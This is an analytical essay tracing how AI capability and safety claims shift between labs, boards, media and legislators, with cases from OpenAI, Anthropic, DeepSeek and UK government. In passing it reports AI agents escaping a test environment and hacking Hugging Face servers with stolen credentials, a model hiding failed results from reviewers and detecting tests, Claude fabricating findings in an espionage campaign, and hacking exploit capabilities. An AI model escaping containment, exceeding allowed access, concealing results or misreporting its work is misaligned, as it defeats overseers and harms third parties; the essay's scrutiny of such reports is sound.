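Zhang and colleagues studied what companies accomplish by making claims about AI capabilities, rather than whether those claims are true. They presented the work in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They collected web pages from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, focusing on models from 2024 and 2025, and compared notes weekly over several rounds of reading.

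Zhang and colleagues found long lists of things that have little in common. OpenAI's GPT-5 page lists both "poetry" and "understanding cancer risk", as though success meant the same in each. Benchmark tables also make a mathematics exam and a set of "economically important tasks" look alike by reporting both as percentages. Zhang and colleagues connect this to how employers and schools came to treat people as bundles of marketable skills. In their view, such talk presents more and more of life as something to rent from an AI company, and correcting false claims won't stop it.

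The study is an interpretation by three researchers who are open about their politics. They don't count how often each pattern occurs, and they chose pages designed to sell, so the study can't show how executives talk elsewhere. Their method suggests neutrality about truth, but they call the field's ambition of artificial general intelligence "categorically impossible" without arguing the point. Still, the study identifies a limit of side-by-side comparison. OpenAI's promise of "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands" contains no number, task or condition to compare. A sentence that can't be matched to any test is best treated as advertising, not passed on as a finding or refuted.

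### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A single overstatement rarely shows why the person made it, but comparing a series of their statements with what they knew at the time could.

| Evidence | If the cause is marketing | If it is sincere belief | If it is loss in retelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages and board papers | More cautious than the public claim | As confident as the public claim | Already garbled, or clear but misread |
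| Timing | Clusters around launches and fundraising | Follows new internal results | Follows the number of people in between |
| Direction of errors | Favours the company, and belittles rivals | Favours AI in general, rivals included | Mixed, once someone counts the dull errors too |
| After a correction | The claim returns in vaguer words | The speaker drops the example and keeps the view | The speaker fixes it and doesn't repeat it |

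OpenAI's actions after October 2025 provide some of this evidence. Weil deleted the post and put his name to a paper that used the accurate phrase, "previously published solutions". In May the company had outside mathematicians check its proof before announcing it. A company that had made an honest mistake would act this way, but so would one whose marketing department had just been embarrassed. The messages Weil, Bubeck and Sellke exchanged before the post went up would be much better evidence, as would any messages from colleagues who objected.

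## Finding out what executives and boards were told

An executive who inflates a claim may have ignored an accurate report or repeated a summary that someone else had inflated. Companies seldom publish the internal documents that would show which happened, so outsiders rely on court testimony, letters from former staff and anonymous accounts.

### How a result reaches the board

The details differ between companies, but a test result usually passes through four groups.

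| Group | What it works from | How a doubt can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation team | The model and records of its answers | The launch date arrives before the team finishes testing |
| Safety review board | The team's write-up | A manager decides that the model doesn't need a review |
| Executives who decide on release | A summary and a recommendation | The summary gives the conclusion without the error range |
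| Board of directors | Whatever the executives report | Directors hear nothing, or hear after the launch |

Directors may also think a model is more dangerous than it is if a team writes up only its alarming tests. Anthropic's procedure for Claude Opus 4 partly addressed this by giving the chief executive an internal critique along with the red team's report. A critique shows disagreement among experts that a single summary can hide.

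Confidentiality and fear can affect a claim at any of these steps. When only a few people are allowed to read a result, few can challenge it, and staff who have seen a colleague lose their job may soften a warning or keep it to themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. He also said communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine. Kokotajlo was describing limits on publication, and executives may have seen more than the public did.

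### OpenAI's board in 2022 and 2023

OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. That autumn Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist and a director, had sent secret memos to three fellow directors. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026) reports that the four had spent weeks discussing whether Altman and his deputy, Greg Brockman, were fit to run the company. Much of the other public evidence comes from a trial in spring 2026, in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission.

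Helen Toner, a director at the time, testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial that Toner wasn't surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". The Daily Journal wrote that the board learned of the launch through social media, which is slightly too broad, because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors and ran the company.

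Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, responded for the company in The Economist in 2024. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This makes the silence easier to understand, since nobody expected the product to become so popular, but it doesn't contradict Toner. She also concluded that Altman did not want to help the board oversee the company, which is an inference about his motives.

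A more serious allegation is that Altman made a false statement about a safety review. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Tasha McCauley, another former director, told the court much the same about GPT-4 Turbo, according to Sarkari Forms. If McCauley learned this from Murati or from the memos, her account doesn't independently corroborate Murati's.

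The allegation became more serious as other people repeated it. Murati said that Altman's statement about the lawyers was false. Peters' article says that Altman "lied", which adds that he knew it was false. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review, which Murati's answer doesn't establish. Molo then put that version to David Schizer, an expert on non-profit organisations, who said that no board could accept such conduct. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer was assuming that Molo could prove the facts, so quoting him without that assumption would present a hypothetical answer as a finding.

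Murati called her criticism "completely management related", in a passage that AIChief reprints. She wanted Altman to lead with clarity and stop undermining her. McCauley went further and said that directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Directors with such doubts can't rely on management's summaries and have to find their own evidence, but most of the people who could supply it work for the chief executive.

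Some information did reach the board. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified about a proposed energy deal with Helion, a fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*, the board knew of that interest, and neither man voted on the deal. One disclosure doesn't resolve complaints about other matters, but it counts against the claim that Altman withheld everything from the board.

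Altman defended himself in general terms at the trial. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). When Molo put it to him that business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI argued that Musk was trying to damage a competitor of his own AI company, xAI. Murati now runs a rival company too, but Sutskever wrote his memos while he still worked at OpenAI.

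OpenAI's strongest evidence is a summary it published in March 2024 of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The review found that the directors had removed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety. It also found that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI commissioned the review and did not publish the full findings, so outsiders can't check how the firm weighed the episodes that witnesses later described. A loss of trust is also compatible with the testimony, since directors can stop trusting what a chief executive says about safety without thinking a particular product is dangerous. Even a witness for Musk, the former safety employee Rosie Campbell, said she had thought at the time that Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart.

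*Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury decided Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits. The verdict therefore does not establish whether Altman misled his board. The testimony is good evidence that several senior people distrusted what Altman told them, but much weaker evidence that any model was released without review.

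### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen login details to hack into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). About a month later, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact, Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

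On 8 October the three researchers gave their side in a published letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and in brief separate posts. OpenAI responded the next day that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026) and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

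| Person | Reason for the dismissal, by their own account | Their defence |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him, orally, that it was the way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still being written |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, she had asked for its removal, and she reported an accidental click within minutes |
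| Balesni | He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety before its near-term interests | He removed sensitive details before sharing material, and kept his managers informed |

"OpenAI fired three researchers for talking to METR" therefore overstates the dispute. Only Korbak says he was given a reason like that, and it concerned how he talked to METR. Forlini (2026) writes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not link it to METR or the Hugging Face incident. "OpenAI fired three researchers for leaking" is also an overstatement. The company has not publicly accused them of giving anything to the press, and they deny being the source of a news story about models that are harder to monitor.

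Korbak, Wang and Balesni signed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* with their first names. The letter contains details that OpenAI could check or contradict, and its signatories have reputations to defend. OpenAI has the records of its investigation but has published only the conclusion. It may have good reasons, such as employees' privacy or the risk of a lawsuit, but readers can't tell which policy each person broke, or whether the policy was clear at the time. Both accounts could be partly right if someone broke a rule about confidential information while trying to make an investigation work.

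OpenAI had an earlier dispute of this kind in 2024, when it dismissed two researchers for alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said the company had told him he was being fired rather than warned because of a memo he had written about its security. OpenAI denied that raising concerns had led to his dismissal. Two such disputes don't prove retaliation, since a company that enforces confidentiality will mostly catch people who talk to outsiders, and safety researchers do that more than most.

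The effect on reporting depends less on OpenAI's reasons than on what the remaining staff believe. If they think they could lose their jobs over a misjudged message to METR, some will send fewer messages. Korbak and colleagues say that people they used to work with have become afraid to speak, but nobody has published a survey of those people. Their letter also contains some evidence that doubts were reaching the company's leaders. Balesni had discussed his work on keeping models monitorable with directors and senior executives, and believed that senior people supported it. The letter does not allege that anyone hid a particular test result from the board.

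### What anonymous staff told Axios

On 24 November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Mills wrote that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. "Multiple frontier AI company employees" also said they felt executives had become out of touch with the severity of the risks.

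The article doesn't support the combined claim that two dozen staff at OpenAI and Anthropic say their bosses are out of touch. The sentence about executives gives no number and names no company, and some of the two dozen sources work outside both companies. One version of the headline called the models "too powerful to ever release", but the article describes an unsettled debate in which some insiders think the problem is fixable and others want companies to stop training new models.

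An anonymous account can establish that people in a position to know told a reporter something, if the reporter checked who they were. It can't show how common their view is, because worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. Two dozen sources are also weaker evidence if several of them heard the same story from the same colleague. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on pacing AI development. That is a better measure of how far concern had spread at the company, but it doesn't show what the signatories thought of their executives.

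Anonymity is a poor reason to dismiss the Axios sources, given what had happened at OpenAI the month before and how little whistleblower law covers, but it does prevent readers from asking what each source had seen. Readers can ask that about the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and said publicly that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a senior colleague agreed in public. Both spoke under their own names, but they were stating a belief about the future, which is different from reporting a test result that executives never received.

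In their replies to Axios, the companies didn't address whether executives were out of touch. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It also said it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. These replies help show what the companies do, but they don't reveal what any executive had read.

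### When the executives may be right

The chief executives' public statements make it hard to believe that they were unaware of the danger. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that an extra year or two for safety work "could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong", as quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). Altman publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on development. The staff who spoke to Mills also feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which is a different complaint from executives being uninformed. Better reporting might help an executive who never received a result, but if an executive read it and released the model anyway, they disagree with the staff or have other priorities, and a clearer summary won't change that.

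Such an executive may have good reasons. Researchers often test a model with its safeguards removed, while the executive is deciding about a product with filters, monitoring and a limited set of users. Executives may also know how earlier models behaved with customers, what rivals are about to release and what a delay would cost. A researcher who works on one kind of failure may know none of this. But executives also gain from an early release, and outsiders can rarely inspect their evidence either.

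Staff can overstate danger as well. People who spend every day looking for dangerous behaviour will find more of it than a typical user does, and their work seems more important if the danger is great. Platformer's 2024 column *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* sympathised with insiders who warn of future problems, but complained that the harms from language models had so far been "funnier than they have been terrifying". That was a reasonable criticism of vague warnings at the time. Two years later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, so some of the warnings may have been early rather than exaggerated.

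Honest people can also read the same result differently. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", and Lopatto took this to mean that there is no clear-cut way to test for safety. To find out whether a particular doubt was lost or overruled, someone would have to compare the evaluators' original write-up with the dated papers that executives and directors received. An outside evaluator could do that with the company's permission. According to Korbak and colleagues, Altman publicly committed on 12 September to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. To allow this comparison, that access would need to include board papers as well as models.

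## Checking what lawmakers are told

Much of what a legislature hears goes on the public record, while board papers rarely leave a company. Outsiders can therefore check a claim made at a hearing more easily than one made to directors, even though legislators are usually further from the evidence. How much of the original result reaches legislators depends partly on the form in which they receive it.

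| Form | What it has room for | What tends to go missing | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written testimony | Several pages, with conditions and links to sources | Detail that the witness considers secret or too technical | The full text, usually on the committee's website |
| Five-minute oral statement | About 750 words for everything the witness wants to raise | Conditions and error ranges | The transcript or a recording |
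| Staff briefing | Slides, questions, sometimes confidential results | Impossible to tell from outside | Often only that it took place |
| Advice from government evaluators | Test results and the evaluators' own judgement | Whatever the developer did not let them test | A letter or report, if the government publishes one |

Government evaluators are the closest legislators have to colleagues who have tested AI models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best known, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

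### Tracing a sentence to its evidence

A reader checking a claim can start with the official transcript, because a news report may have cut a quotation short. The reader can then turn to the witness's written statement, which the US Senate prints in the same volume. From there, the reader can follow the statement's sources back until they reach someone who tested a model or find no further source.

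The sources cited in a letter to lawmakers may not include a test of the AI models it discusses. In June 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked its chairman to call Trump administration officials to a hearing on AI. Her letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, has 11 footnotes. Warren supports her claim that the Treasury secretary's policies were making banks more vulnerable to AI-enabled cyberattacks by citing a letter she had written five days earlier. For the growing risks from models like Anthropic's Claude Mythos, she cites that month's executive order on AI. Neither source is a test of a model. The claims may still be right, but a reader would have to check at least one more document to find out.

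### Amodei on biological weapons in 2023

Dario Amodei's testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023 is easy to trace because both the written and spoken versions survive. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) describes a six-month study in which Anthropic and biosecurity experts asked whether AI could supply the specialised knowledge that makes some steps towards a biological weapon difficult. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record of the hearing, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), contains the spoken version and the senators' responses.

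| Version | What models could do in 2023 | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's written testimony | Fill in some steps, "but incompletely and unreliably" | In 2 to 3 years, "a substantial risk" that they could fill in all the missing pieces | If nobody puts appropriate safeguards in place |
| Amodei's oral statement | The same | The same | None |
| Opening remarks by Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair | Not mentioned | "2 years" before some of the most severe biological dangers, and perhaps less | None |

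The condition matters to a legislator because it makes the forecast an argument for requiring safeguards. Without it, the danger seems inevitable, although Amodei went on to tell the senators that Anthropic had added protections to its own models.

Blumenthal spoke before Amodei and was working from the written testimony. He said the wait might be shorter than two years because the number of chips, their speed and the effectiveness of algorithms were improving so fast. But Amodei had already listed those three trends as the reason for expecting rapid progress, so Blumenthal was counting them twice. He also credited the timeline to "a number of" the witnesses. Amodei was the only witness who put a date on a biological threat in his opening statement. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, mentioned five years in his, but for human-level intelligence.

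Amodei called the forecast a "straightforward extrapolation", which makes it sound firmer than it was. By his figures, the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or from 32-fold over two years to 8,000-fold over three. Amodei's testimony gave no figure for how much growth a model would need before it could fill in the missing steps, and that part of the forecast was expert judgement.

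The senators couldn't examine the study behind the claim either. Amodei described the findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered private briefings, which is reasonable for research that could help an attacker. He said the officials already briefed had found the results disquieting, but their reaction is not separate evidence. Anthropic published a short account the same week, saying that experts had spent more than 150 hours testing the models. Anthropic also wrote that the models' effect on a bad actor's chances was probably small at that point but growing fairly fast, which would have been useful for the senators to hear.

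### How the news retold it

Reuters quoted Amodei as saying, "We found that today's AI tools can fill in some of these steps." It ended the sentence there, omitting his next words, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". The article did convey his caution in another form, reporting him as saying that AI was not yet capable of helping to build a biological weapon. *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, a digest by the advocacy group the Center for AI Policy, began its quotations from Amodei with the forecast and omitted the finding about existing models.

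The Washington Times (2023) wrote that new AI tools "will fuel" the spread of bioweapons, where Amodei had described a risk. Fox News kept the uncertainty, writing that AI "could be just a few years away" from giving bad actors this ability. Bloomberg News' *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) reported him warning that AI was much closer than anticipated to overtaking human intelligence, which is nearer to Bengio's opening statement than to Amodei's. The headline of TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) linked human extinction to the bioweapons risk, although Amodei had treated bioweapons as a medium-term danger and extinction as a separate, long-term one. The same page also misidentified him as a senator.

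### How the forecast looks now

Amodei's forecast was for July 2025 to July 2026. Early evidence was against any large effect. In January 2024, the research organisation RAND found no statistically significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model. That month, an OpenAI trial with 100 people found small improvements that could have been due to chance. Both studies used models from 2023, so they support Amodei's description of models at the time as helping "incompletely and unreliably", but they don't test his forecast.

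By May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed its ASL-3 protections, and OpenAI reached a similar position on ChatGPT agent in July. A randomised trial run by the research group Active Site in the summer of 2025 gave more reason for scepticism. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to work with viruses. About 5% of those with access to AI models completed the core tasks, against nearly 7% of those with only the internet. So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit from AI, and the AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks.

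Amodei correctly predicted that the models would become much more useful in biology within two to three years, and he did so early enough to be worth listening to. The public evidence doesn't show that they could "fill in all the missing pieces" for a novice when that period began. An absence of attacks wouldn't settle whether they could, because his written forecast assumed no safeguards, and the leading developers had added some.

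### Altman in 2023 and 2025

Sam Altman testified to the Senate in May 2023 and again in May 2025, and the two appearances differed mainly in what he emphasised.

| | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the hearing | Oversight of AI | Winning the AI race |
| Main danger | The industry could "cause significant harm to the world" | The United States could lose its lead to China |
| Main requests | An agency to license the most capable models, safety standards, independent audits | Light federal rules, and faster building of data centres and power supply |
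| Government approval | He proposed licences that the agency could withdraw | He agreed that a heavy-handed approval process would be "disastrous" |

At the second hearing, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman about a "heavy-handed" system of prior approval. Altman said it would be disastrous and didn't dispute the description, but he also said that some rules and guardrails were necessary. The common retelling, that he told Congress regulation would be disastrous, therefore overstates what he said. Still, he had moved a long way from his own proposal, because a licence that a company needs before it can build its strongest models is a form of prior approval.

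Altman had respectable reasons to move away from licensing. Critics had complained in 2023 that it would protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, and Chinese developers had since caught up faster than many Americans expected. A new administration also wanted fewer rules, which made it a bad time to ask for a licensing agency. None of these reasons meant the models had become less dangerous. Three weeks before the 2025 hearing, OpenAI wrote in the system card for o3 that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats. A senator who relied on Altman's prepared remarks would have come away less worried than someone who had read the card. Such testimony can understate the risk even when every statement in it is true, and the only way to notice is to read what the company published elsewhere at the time.

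Even a warning from Altman's first testimony became stronger when it was repeated to lawmakers. In May 2023 he told a subcommittee that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". Two months later, citing that testimony, Bengio told the same subcommittee that it could go "terribly wrong".

### The spying campaign of November 2025

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The company said that AI had carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people had stepped in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each campaign. The attackers got into only a small number of their targets.

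Anthropic didn't publish a denominator for the 80 to 90% figure. Counting individual actions would probably put the AI's share above 90%, since the model made thousands of requests and the people made a few decisions. Counting hours of skilled labour saved, or decisions that determined whether an intrusion succeeded, could give a very different figure. People had chosen the targets and built the system that directed the model. "AI did 80 to 90% of the work" is therefore a stronger claim than "80 to 90% of the tactical work", and "AI ran the campaign" is stronger still.

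Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings to the attackers and sometimes made them up, but few people repeated this caveat. Claude claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Within a day, the company also had to correct its announcement, which had said that the AI made thousands of requests per second. It meant thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

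Security researchers objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check its account. Companies that report an intrusion usually publish technical traces so that other organisations can look for the same attacker, but Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, said the attackers were not doing anything new. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, doubted that they could get such obedient work from models that regularly frustrated everybody else. The lack of traces is a stronger objection than Tentler's, which relies on experience. Anthropic's own description of false findings suggests that the attackers were frustrated too. The missing traces make the report hard to verify, but they aren't evidence that the campaign didn't happen. Anthropic was describing the misuse of its own product, which is embarrassing but also good publicity for its warnings.

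In Congress, the qualifiers soon disappeared. On the basis of a single espionage campaign, Senator Chris Murphy wrote on social media that AI would destroy us sooner than we think unless regulation became a priority at once. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Murphy was being manipulated by people who wanted to regulate open-source models out of existence. He treated their alleged motive as if it disproved the report.

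Andrew Garbarino, who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, invited Amodei to testify. Garbarino said that a foreign adversary had used a commercial AI system for nearly an entire operation with minimal human involvement. His account was close to Anthropic's summary but omitted the AI's invented findings and the low number of successful intrusions. Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's red team, appeared before the committee in December. Calling a witness was a sensible use of the report because members could ask Graham what the percentage counted, but the report alone would have been a poor basis for a statute.

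### The price of DeepSeek

A single number is easier to repeat than a judgement, and people can end up treating it as a measure of something nobody measured. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a technical report on its model V3 that gave the cost of training as $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of processor time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated in the same passage that this excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the purchase of the chips.

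The figure became famous a month later, after DeepSeek released a second model, R1, built on V3. People repeated "$6 million" as the cost of R1, or of competing with American companies that spent billions. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value. That day, President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call and welcomed the prospect of spending less for the same result.

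Some sceptics were also wrong to dismiss the number as a lie. Anyone can check that it is plausible. For each piece of text, training takes roughly six operations per active parameter (an adjustable number in the model). V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion pieces, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. To finish in the reported processor hours, the chips would have to run at about 35% of their standard peak speed, which is ordinary for a well-run project.

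The mistake was to compare one company's final training run with other companies' entire budgets. Amodei wrote that January that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He was arguing for stricter controls on selling chips to China, so he had a reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement, but he compared like with like. On his comparison, V3 was several times cheaper to train than an American model from some months earlier. That was an impressive saving, but far smaller than the thousandfold one that "$6 million against billions" implies.

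### The 10^26 line

American rules use another number, the amount of computation used in training, in place of a judgement about a model's ability. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Biden's officials meant the figure as a placeholder until the Commerce Department defined something better. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same threshold that year in SB 53, its law on frontier AI.

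Lawmakers want to know whether a model could do serious harm, but no one can measure that before the model exists. A developer can calculate in advance how many operations training will take, and an inspector can check that number against hardware records. A threshold of 10^26 operations also spares universities and small companies, since training at that scale would cost about $160 million at DeepSeek's efficiency and price. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study the governance of computing power, defended such thresholds in 2024 as a first filter for deciding which models deserve closer tests. When a threshold is used this way, crossing it does not mean that a model is dangerous.

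One argument against the threshold is that it leaves out algorithms. Amodei told the Senate that a model's power depends on the number of chips, their speed and the effectiveness of the algorithms. If algorithms become twice as efficient every year, as he estimated, an ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about an eighth of that three years later, so a fixed threshold would let through stronger models each year. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it more time to reason, which adds nothing to the training total. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that the relationship between computing and risk was too uncertain and changeable for a hard-coded threshold.

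DeepSeek's V3, the model behind the alarm of January 2025, was trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation that triggered reporting under Biden's order. An American company could therefore have built it without reporting anything under the order.

That is a good reason to revise the threshold regularly, as California's law provides for, and to add tests of what models can do. It is a weaker reason to abolish the threshold, because the alternatives are harder to apply before training starts. The worst use of the threshold is in conversation, when people assume that models above it are dangerous and models below it are safe.

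### Burnham on self-improving AI

British prime minister Andy Burnham gave his warning of 30 November 2026 in evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of parliament, though it is often called a speech. He said the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, at which AI could improve itself without human direction. The main source is a public four-page letter that AISI's directors had written to him the day before, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

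In its central sentence, the directors said they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham included the hedge when he read the sentence aloud, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). That is unusually faithful for a politician arguing for an international agreement.

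Later accounts dropped or weakened the hedge. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) left the sentence out, although Burnham's staff published the letter itself ten minutes later. ABC News, carrying an Associated Press report, changed "highly uncertain" to "not certain", which suggests the speaker is fairly sure. The headline of Faisal's article, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026), changed "could" to "is". The headline of Woollacott's article, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026), focused on AI operating without control, but the letter was mainly about AI developing new AI. An AI-generated summary above the Straits Times article made a smaller change that tends to soften the warning. The institute had found "no reliable evidence" that existing safety techniques would be adequate for much stronger systems, but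 the summary said there was no reliable "proof", which is a far milder complaint.

Faisal reports that the institute's evidence in the letter included the companies' own figures on how far they already use AI to develop AI. OpenAI valued the September use of its research agents at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Anthropic said AI had led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Nobody has independently audited either number, and both are still company claims even though they appear in a government letter.

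Both figures also need their qualifiers. OpenAI's measures how much AI its staff used, not what the AI achieved, and stock is a large part of pay at such companies. Anthropic's depends on what counts as leading. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, kept the verb in quotation marks, while KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* dropped them and described the work as "building its next AI models". The growth in Anthropic's figure is striking, but it can't be projected far forward, because two more doublings would take the share past 100%.

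The other source is the institute's own testing, which found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers. When asked to review transcripts for known safety violations, the model missed them in 19% of cases, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, the written reasoning behind the actions. Faisal puts the hidden results and the missed violations in one sentence, so a hurried reader could easily mistake 19% for the rate of hiding results. In 85% of runs, the model suspected it was being tested. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual or may play along with what looks like an exercise, so the results could err in either direction.

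These tests are good evidence that current oversight has serious gaps. They don't measure how close AI is to improving itself without people. On that question, the letter relies more on the companies' figures. Burnham had also spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier, and no outsider can check what they told him. His warning is well supported as an account of what informed people fear, but less so as an estimate of when those fears might come true.

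Burnham's claims about cyberattacks had weaker support. According to ABC News, he told the committee that an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had been "enabled using AI tools", but his office said that investigations were continuing and that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI. He also said that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The Straits Times doesn't give a count for either period or explain how attacks were classified as AI-assisted, so a legislator who wants to repeat the comparison should ask Burnham's office for the counts and the method of classification.

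## One claim followed from the laboratory to an executive order

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company decided not to release it to the public. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on the cyber abilities of AI models. Most of what people wrote in between is public, so a reader can follow one claim from the test to the order and see where it changed.

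On the first day, Anthropic published a technical post by its testers, a system card, and a launch statement for Project Glasswing. The project gave the model to selected companies and open-source groups so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers found them.

### 181 exploits against 2

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on the web browser Firefox. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs code from web pages, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had fixed them in the next version. When Anthropic's testers asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for these flaws, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times.

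Most of the qualifiers are in a footnote and the system card. The testers used software that imitated part of Firefox but lacked its sandbox, the barrier that keeps a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer. Anthropic says in the card that Mythos Preview had 250 attempts, five from each of 50 groups of crashes, and that nearly every success used the same two flaws. When the testers removed those flaws and reran the test, the success rate fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, or about 11 attempts in 250, according to *Firefox 147*, a web page that summarises the card's charts.

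The figure of 181 counts successful attempts, most of them at the same two targets. Mythos Preview could exploit four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably. Mythos Preview was far better by either count, but someone who hears "181 exploits" will probably imagine 181 different ways into Firefox. The test also covered only writing exploits, because Opus 4.6 had already found the flaws.

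To see whether Mythos Preview could find flaws itself, the testers put a real program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies at once, each starting from a different file, and used a final copy to filter out trivial reports. Carlini and colleagues report that, "when directed by a user to do so", the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maintainers) in all the leading operating systems and browsers.

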